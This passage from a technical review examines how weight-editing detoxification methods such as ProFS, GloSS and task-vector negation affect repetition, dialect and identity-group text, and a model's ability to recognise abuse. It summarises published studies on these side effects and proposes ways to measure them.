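That measure is the entropy of two- and three-token sequences, which falls when a model repeats itself. ProFS lowered it from 5.44 to 4.24 in Llama 3.1 and by at least 0.77 in every other model except Qwen3-8B, where it fell by 0.17. GloSS lowered it by 0.06 to 0.46, and DPO by at most 0.24. ProFS therefore seems to have made most of these models noticeably more repetitive, and the repetition may account for some of its reduction in toxicity.

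GloSS also produces repetitive text with low toxicity scores, at least occasionally. In one published example, the edited Qwen3-8B produces four statements that it isn't interested in someone's business, and Detoxify scores the toxicity at only 0.012. But repetition can also raise toxicity. The unedited GPT-J's response to the same prompt called someone an idiot five times and scored 0.997.

Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a poor way to detect such loops, as the LLaMA experiments with subtracted adapters suggested. Scoring the output with a second model, as Uppaal and colleagues did for GPT-2 medium, is also a poor way to detect them, because repeated text is easy to predict and so gets a low perplexity.

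### Which models remain untested

The table shows who ran the main tests of the two projection methods.

| Method tested | Who ran the test | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ProFS | Its creators | GPT-2 medium, GPT-J, OPT-6.7B, Mistral 7B, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
| ProFS, as released by its creators | Singh and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, GPT-J, Mistral 7B, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
| ProFS, applied to new models | The GloSS team | Qwen3 (4B, 8B and 14B), Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-J |
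| GloSS | Its creators | The same six models |

The largest of these models has 14 billion parameters. None uses a mixture-of-experts design, which is common in large open-weight models and sends each token through only some of the feed-forward blocks. In such a model, a projection would have to edit the value matrices of all those blocks, including ones that the toxic and clean sentences rarely activate.

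Apart from the fine-tuned Mistral, these are also base models, which are trained to continue text and have little or no training as assistants. The GloSS team attacked the three Qwen3 models with GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that search for prompts to get past a model's safeguards, and found lower toxicity after the edit. But base models have few safeguards to get past. Chat models have learned to recognise abuse and refuse to produce it, and deleting toxic directions could weaken that ability as well as reduce the abuse.

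## What knowledge about social groups, dialects and toxicity itself is removed as well?

Detoxifying a language model can make it worse at writing about minority groups and at handling dialects such as African-American English. Two studies from 2021 measured this effect with other detoxification methods. Negation and projection rely on similarly biased data, so they probably cause some of the same damage. No published study seems to have tested a negated or projected model on dialect text, or checked whether such a model gets worse at recognising abuse.

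### How group names and dialect get into the edit

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace the problem to two biases in toxicity datasets. Many toxic comments target minority groups, so the names of those groups appear more often in toxic text than in ordinary text (sampling bias). Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English also often mistake it for abuse, so they label some harmless comments toxic (annotation bias).

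Negation can pick up both biases through ordinary word frequencies. Suppose the original model gives "gay" a 0.1% chance of coming next in some harmless sentence, and the toxic copy gives it 0.4% because many of its training comments attack gay people. By the same log-odds calculation as before, subtracting half of the task vector lowers the chance to about 0.05%, just as it would for an insult. Subtracting the difference between a toxic and a civil fine-tune would avoid this only if the civil comments mentioned gay people as often as the toxic ones did.

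Projection picks up group names differently, because ProFS ignores the sign of each difference. Let $m_i^+$ be 1 if the toxic half of pair $i$ mentions a group and 0 if it doesn't, let $m_i^-$ be the same for the clean half, and let $g$ be the vector that a mention adds. The difference between the two halves then contains $(m_i^+-m_i^-)\,g$. If the two halves mention the group independently, with probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, then

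$$\mathbb{E}[m^+-m^-]=p^+-p^-,\qquad \mathbb{E}[(m^+-m^-)^2]=p^+(1-p^-)+p^-(1-p^+)$$

If 20% of the toxic halves and 20% of the clean halves mention the group, the average difference is zero. But only one half mentions it in 32% of the pairs, and the SVD depends on the squared differences, which don't cancel out. Balancing how often each side mentions a group would therefore prevent the problem in a method that averages the differences, such as DPO's first step, but ProFS would require both halves of each pair to mention the same group. The edit deletes $g$ only if it is strong enough to rank among the top $k$ directions, which is more likely when $k$ is 10 than when it is 2.

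A fairer toxicity classifier would help developers choose better training text, but correcting for fairness can make a classifier wrongly label some harmless comments as toxic with high confidence. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) compares an ordinary classifier with two corrected for fairness between groups, using harmless comments that mention an identity. The ordinary classifier gave none of these comments a toxicity probability above 0.99, while the corrected ones gave 1.5% to 4.3% of them a probability that high. This happened even though one of the corrected classifiers lowered the average score for comments mentioning white people from 0.214 to 0.129.

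Anti-experts are sensitive to this kind of error because researchers train them only on comments with high toxicity scores, often above 0.8. Human raters produced the scores in Civil Comments, so the classifier's error wouldn't directly affect experiments that use them, but it would affect a developer who used a classifier to collect new toxic text.

### What the published pairs and directions contain

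Uppaal and colleagues print four of the pairs they used for ProFS. In one pair, the clean half describes a television advertisement featuring Donald Trump Jr., while in the toxic half the advertisement features the rapper Snoop Dogg, along with a derogatory word for a sex worker and an obscenity. The two halves therefore differ in the race and profession of the person they describe, as well as in toxicity.

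In the clean half of another pair, two cartoon characters visit a family farm in Minnesota. The toxic half is a favourable review of some episodes, and the closest it comes to abuse is a title containing the word "Kill". Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the toxic halves aren't entirely toxic, but point out that ProFS reduces toxicity anyway. That shows the edit still removes toxicity when the pairs are poor, but not that it leaves everything else in place.

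Four examples are too few to show whether the toxic halves mention Black people or women more often than the clean ones. But the full set of 24,576 pairs is public, so anyone could count the names of groups in each half without running a model. Given how the SVD works, the share of pairs in which only one half mentions a given group would be more useful than those counts.

The directions contain informal English as well as swearing. In Qwen3-0.6B, *Projecting Out the Malice* lists "kinda" and "gotta" alongside swearwords among the top tokens of the strongest direction at layer 21. At layer 12, the top tokens are "ratified" and fragments of "municipal" and "international". The paper attributes such formal directions to noise, but they could instead be the formal end of a direction that runs from formal to casual English. The clean half of each pair continues a sentence from Wikipedia, so it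 would consistently be more formal than the toxic half. Printing the tokens at the opposite end of the direction would show which explanation is right.

These edits could also remove sexual vocabulary. The direction at layer 16 of GPT-2 that promotes "genitals", "sexually" and a word for rape ranks third, so an edit with $k$ = 2 does not remove it. But an edit with $k$ = 10, the value used for the larger models, could easily delete a similar direction. GloSS already removes directions that mix abuse with ordinary words for men and women. People need sexual vocabulary to ask about a medical symptom, teach sex education or report an assault, and none of the published evaluations of these edits covers such uses.

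### What other methods did to dialect and group names

Xu and colleagues tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2 medium:

- DAPT fine-tunes the whole model on non-toxic comments.
- PPLM steers the model as it writes.
- GeDi adjusts GPT-2's word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model.
- Filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic one.

All four used Civil Comments, the corpus that Ilharco and colleagues used to train their toxic copies. Xu and colleagues left out comments that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic.

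They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. Some were in African-American English, some were matching versions in what they call White-Aligned English, and 1,000 others contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minority identities. The three methods that change the model's probabilities all did disproportionate damage to the dialect and identity tweets. (Filtering can't change perplexity, because it acts only on finished text.)

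Stronger detoxification widened the gap in GPT-2's perplexity between African-American English and the matching White-Aligned tweets. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English. Under the strongest GeDi setting that Xu and colleagues plotted, it was almost 400 times as high. That setting probably makes the model nearly unusable, since GeDi's default strength gives almost infinite perplexity, and they used a hundredth of that strength in their main comparison. But the gap widened with every method they tested.

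Xu and colleagues also had models continue the first halves of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in White-Aligned English, adding 30 tokens to each. Crowdworkers then chose between a detoxified continuation and one from plain GPT-2. The detoxified text was less toxic, but its quality was consistently lower after African-American English prompts than after White-Aligned ones. The largest drop was in how well the text stayed on topic. For GeDi, crowdworkers preferred the detoxified text on this measure only half as often after African-American English prompts as after White-Aligned ones.

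In one example, a tweet describes confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and the writer mentions being a virgin. The DAPT model continues the story of the confrontation when given the White-Aligned version, but when given the African-American English version, it switches to someone in their 60s wearing a dress and talking about a husband.

Xu and colleagues note that part of the damage comes from the change of setting, since the methods learned from news-site comments and the test used tweets. This change should affect both dialects, so it explains the general rise in perplexity better than the gap between them. Xu and colleagues also used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from the identity set, and Perspective tends to flag harmless mentions of minorities. The test may therefore lack the harmless tweets that a biased method would damage most, in which case the true gap is larger.

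### What filtering the training data removed

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar gaps in models trained on text already filtered for toxicity. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, after deleting every document whose Perspective toxicity score exceeded a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. They measured the damage as loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

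The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors, and more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. The largest rise was for Hispanic Americans, even though the unfiltered model had predicted text about them best (a loss of 3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans). A developer therefore can't tell which groups an intervention will harm from which groups the original model predicts poorly.

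The model already did worse on African-American English than on White-Aligned English before filtering, and the gap grew afterward. The original losses were 5.53 on tweets in African-American English and 4.77 on White-Aligned tweets, so perplexity was about twice as high on the former. Only 0.07% of the documents in C4 are in African-American English, so the model had little of the dialect to learn from even before filtering.

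The strictest filter raised loss by 0.17 on the least toxic web documents (about 19% in perplexity), 0.27 on Wikipedia articles (about 31%) and 0.90 on the documents that Perspective rated most toxic (about 146%). Much of the last increase is intended, but it also includes higher loss on any harmless text that Perspective misjudged as toxic. Human ratings showed almost no loss of quality. The share of text that people found comprehensible changed by at most 1%, the share they found grammatical by at most 4%, and the share they found consistent with the prompt by at most 1%.

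Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the toxicity of the generated text. After strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5.

Developers typically choose λ or $k$ by strengthening the edit for as long as the toxicity score falls and perplexity stays acceptable. If many of the remaining high-scoring outputs are harmless sentences about gay people, a stronger edit can lower the score by removing those sentences.

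Automatic scores can also create an apparent dialect gap. With prompts in African-American English, the strictest model had a 22% chance of producing at least one continuation scored as toxic by Perspective, compared with 14% for White-Aligned prompts. Human raters found no clear difference. Their average toxicity scores, each based on only 100 samples, were 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, with standard errors nearly as large as the averages or larger.

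### How much of this applies to weight editing

Neither study tested negation or projection. Xu and colleagues argue that the damage comes from detoxifying with biased labels rather than from any particular technique, and that other ways of controlling a model's output will likely have the same problem. Their evidence supports this fairly well for the methods they tried, which work in quite different ways. Weight editing would probably cause the same kind of damage, but the amounts measured in these studies don't carry over to it.

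The case is strongest for negation, which moves the weights away from comments that mention minorities more often. DAPT moves them toward comments that mention minorities less often, so both should make such mentions rarer. Negation also uses the same corpus, and λ plays much the same role as GeDi's strength setting. But the usual limit of 0.5 on the rise in Wikipedia perplexity rules out damage as large as GeDi's worst results, at least on Wikipedia text.

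That rule does little to protect individual words, though. Suppose an edit halves the probability of "gay" and changes nothing else. In a 30-token sentence that contains the word once, loss per token rises by $\ln 2/30$, or 0.023, so perplexity rises by about 2%. If one in a thousand sentences of that length contains the word, perplexity on the whole test set rises by about 0.002%.

Welbl and colleagues prove a similar result for filters applied to finished text. If a filter accepts every text with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the loss per token on a document of $n$ tokens can rise by at most

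$$\frac{-\ln\varepsilon}{n}$$

A filter that blocked nine out of ten texts about female actors would therefore raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.023. The proof doesn't cover weight edits, but the practical advice still applies to them. A large gap in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but a small gap doesn't rule it out, so someone also has to check what the model writes when the prompt leaves the subject open.

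The evidence that projection does this kind of harm is less direct. PPLM could have steered the toxic halves of the ProFS pairs toward group names as well as insults. But both halves start from Wikipedia sentences, so they probably contain very little African-American English. If projection harms the dialect, it is more likely because it removes informal English in general. Projection also has a fixed strength and deletes only a few directions, which limits the damage in a way that GeDi's setting doesn't.

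### Bias tests on negated models

Dige, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran the closest direct test of a negated model in *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning*. They aimed to reduce stereotyping rather than toxicity itself. They trained LoRA anti-experts on stereotyped sentences from the StereoSet dataset and on toxic Civil Comments entries that attacked an identity or were sexually explicit, then negated the adapters with λ = 0.6.

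They scored the results with the *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) benchmark, which covers nine types of bias, mostly through stereotypes about historically disadvantaged groups in the United States. Each item is a pair of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so an unbiased model would score 0.5.

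| | Bias score before and after | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.656, 0.604 | 16.42, 16.78 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.670, 0.606 | 14.32, 14.64 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.681, 0.636 | 12.29, 12.58 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.667, 0.588 | 8.79, 8.89 |

The bias score fell in all four models, so negating a model trained partly on attacks against minorities didn't make them favour stereotypes more. In Llama-2-7B, the score fell nearly halfway to 0.5, while perplexity rose by only about 1%. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell by 0.3% in that model and by less than 5% in the others.

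The result doesn't show that the models can still write about those minorities, and it could even partly reflect a loss of that ability. The two sentences in a CrowS-Pairs item usually differ only in the words that name a group, for example "women" in the stereotyped sentence and "men" in the other. If a model gives the version with "women" a slightly higher probability, an edit that makes the model less likely to write "women" in any context will make the version with "men" the more probable one, and the bias score will fall. An anti-expert trained on identity attacks is especially likely to have this effect, since almost all of its training comments name a group. Measuring the same models on harmless sentences about each group would show how much of the improvement comes from naming groups less often.

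A second line of work studies how task vectors affect fairness, but adds them instead of subtracting them. In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) trained a separate hate-speech detector on posts about each of several gender and racial groups. They then turned each detector into a task vector and added the vectors together. Most of their text results come from Llama-2-7B and about 6,900 short posts from a Berkeley dataset.

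Two metrics measured fairness. Demographic parity difference compares how often the detector flags posts about different groups, and equalized odds difference compares how often it makes mistakes on them. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, adding the vectors improved fairness for five of seven gender groups but only three of eight racial groups. Giving extra weight to the vector for women improved accuracy on posts about trans women but tended to worsen fairness for men. Giving extra weight to the vector for Native Americans worsened overall fairness, while accuracy stayed about the same.

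They also derive a bound on demographic parity difference (DPD):

$$\text{DPD} \le 2L\sum_g |\lambda_g-1|\,\|\tau_g\|$$

Here $\tau_g$ is the task vector for group $g$, $\lambda_g$ is its scaling coefficient, and $L$ limits how fast the detector's scores can change as the weights change. The bound is zero when every coefficient is 1, and it grows faster for groups with long task vectors. But the derivation assumes that the model treats all groups equally when every coefficient is 1, and that the coefficients add up to the number of groups. The bound therefore applies to changes in the balance between groups and gives no guarantee for subtracting a toxic task vector.

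The effects differed from group to group while accuracy barely changed. This matters for detoxification because an edit could harm one group and help another, and an average over all groups would hide both. These experiments didn't involve negation or generated text, so they don't show whether negating a *toxicity* vector has such effects.

### Can an edited model still recognise abuse?

Recognising abuse is a different ability from writing it. A model that moderates comments, or helps a teacher explain why a word is offensive, needs a good deal of knowledge about toxic language. Uppaal and colleagues themselves ask whether ProFS deletes entire toxic concepts, so that the model can no longer discuss them harmlessly.

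The model's ability to recognize toxicity may survive projection fairly well, because ProFS leaves the lower layers, attention and all the keys unchanged. An abusive comment can therefore still produce its usual activations through the first half of the network. But recognition could suffer if later layers rely on what the edited blocks used to write along the toxic directions, as the classifier in Wang and colleagues' BERT experiment relied on the deleted directions.

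The effect of negation is harder to predict. Training on toxic comments teaches a model what such comments look like, and subtracting the task vector could remove some of that knowledge. A negated model should assign toxic text a lower probability than the original did, but a model can give an insult a very low probability and still classify it correctly when asked.

Uppaal and colleagues tested whether ProFS had removed toxic concepts by giving two prompts to a Mistral 7B model edited with the toxicity pairs. The first asked about the history of a common four-letter swearword. The edited model answered that the word is Germanic, linked it to older words meaning "to strike", and dated its first appearance in English to 1500. The second asked for a professional and empathetic explanation of why a list of swearwords, sexual terms and a racial slur can be harmful. The model said that such words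 can offend people, and that one of them might offend a Black person because people often use it as a racial slur.

These answers show little more than that the edited model can still discuss the topics. Even if the two prompts were a random sample, two successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. The published examples also don't include the unedited model's answers, so readers can't tell whether the edit made the answers worse.

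The accuracy check was also weak. Uppaal and colleagues note that the facts in the first answer are consistent with what ChatGPT said. But the answer cites an Old English word, *fæccan*, as meaning "to strike", and the similar word *feccan* meant "to fetch". The original Mistral might have made the same mistake, so this isn't evidence that the edit damaged the model.

Both prompts also make the task easier because they contain the offensive words, which the unedited attention layers can copy. A harder prompt would test whether the model can retrieve the knowledge itself. It could describe a slur and ask the model to name it, or show a hostile message that contains no slur and ask what is wrong with it.

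The paper's Wi-Fi and fake-banking examples don't bear on this question, because they come from the HH-Golden edit and concern crime, not abusive language.

### The one before-and-after measurement

Welbl and colleagues measured toxicity detection, though in models trained on filtered data, not models with edited weights. They trained one simple linear classifier on the internal vectors of their standard model and another on those of the model with the strictest filter. The F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts a classifier finds with the share of texts it flags that are actually toxic, was 0.78 for the standard model and 0.73 for the filtered one.

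The strictest filter deleted 78% of the documents, including everything that Perspective scored as even slightly toxic, but the model's internal vectors still separated toxic from non-toxic text almost as well as before. Milder interventions might therefore do little harm to the model's ability to recognize toxicity.

Filtering removes training examples in the hope that the model never learns to write abuse, while ProFS deletes the directions that best separate toxic from non-toxic text. ProFS could therefore damage detection more than filtering does, even if it affects the model's writing much less overall. A newly trained classifier measures only whether the information is present in the model's vectors, not whether the model uses it when asked to judge a comment.

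Welbl and colleagues warn that making a model worse at detecting toxicity could weaken methods that rely on it to catch its own toxic output. One such method is Self-Examination, which the GloSS team tested. A developer might edit a model and then have it check its own answers. If the edit impairs the model's ability to recognize toxicity, the two methods together could work worse than their separate results suggest.

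### How to measure what an edit removes

A test of production could use the matching tweets from Xu and colleagues' experiment. Let $\ell_0$ be the original model's average loss and $\ell_1$ the edited model's. The extra damage to African-American English (AAE), compared with White-Aligned English (WAE), is

$$D=\big[\ell_1(\text{AAE})-\ell_0(\text{AAE})\big]-\big[\ell_1(\text{WAE})-\ell_0(\text{WAE})\big]$$

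A value of zero means that the edit harmed both dialects equally. The same formula works for identity mentions. For example, Xu and colleagues' results for PPLM give $\ln 4.3-\ln 2.1$, or about 0.72, which means that the factor by which perplexity rose was about twice as large for the identity tweets as for the comparison tweets.

Matched tweets would also separate dialect from informality. Both versions of a tweet are casual, so an edit that removed only casual English should raise the loss on both and leave $D$ near zero. For identity mentions, the best comparison would use pairs of harmless sentences that differ only in the group they name. People should decide which sentences are harmless, since selecting them with Perspective or Detoxify would bring the classifier's bias into the test.

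An edit that makes the model avoid a subject may not show up in the loss, so the test also needs generated text. A researcher could give the original and edited models the same neutral openings, such as the start of a story about a wedding or a neighbourhood, and count how often each group appears in the continuations. Human raters, including speakers of the dialect, could judge whether the text stays on topic and sounds natural.

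To test recognition, both models would classify the same posts, which people had already labelled as hateful or harmless. These should include hostile posts without slurs and harmless posts that quote or discuss slurs, because a model can classify most other posts by spotting bad words. Most of the edited models are base models, so the prompt would need a few worked examples. Training a new linear classifier on each model's internal vectors, as Welbl and colleagues did, would help explain any drop in accuracy. If the new classifier still did well while the prompted answers got worse, the edit would have left the information in place but made it harder for the model to use.

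The results would need to be broken down by group, which requires more data than an overall score. The gender set in the Berkeley dataset has 2,057 posts about women but only 148 about trans women. At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points for posts about women and 6.4 for posts about trans women. Comparing the two models post by post would narrow these margins, but a drop of two or three points on posts about trans women could still go unnoticed.

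Each test also needs a control edit that does a similar amount of general damage. For projection, the control could remove a random subspace of the same size, as in GloSS. For negation, it could subtract a task vector trained on civil comments, scaled to cause the same rise in Wikipedia perplexity. If the control edit harmed African-American English just as much, the cause would be general damage to a dialect the model already handles poorly, and choosing better toxicity data wouldn't fix it.
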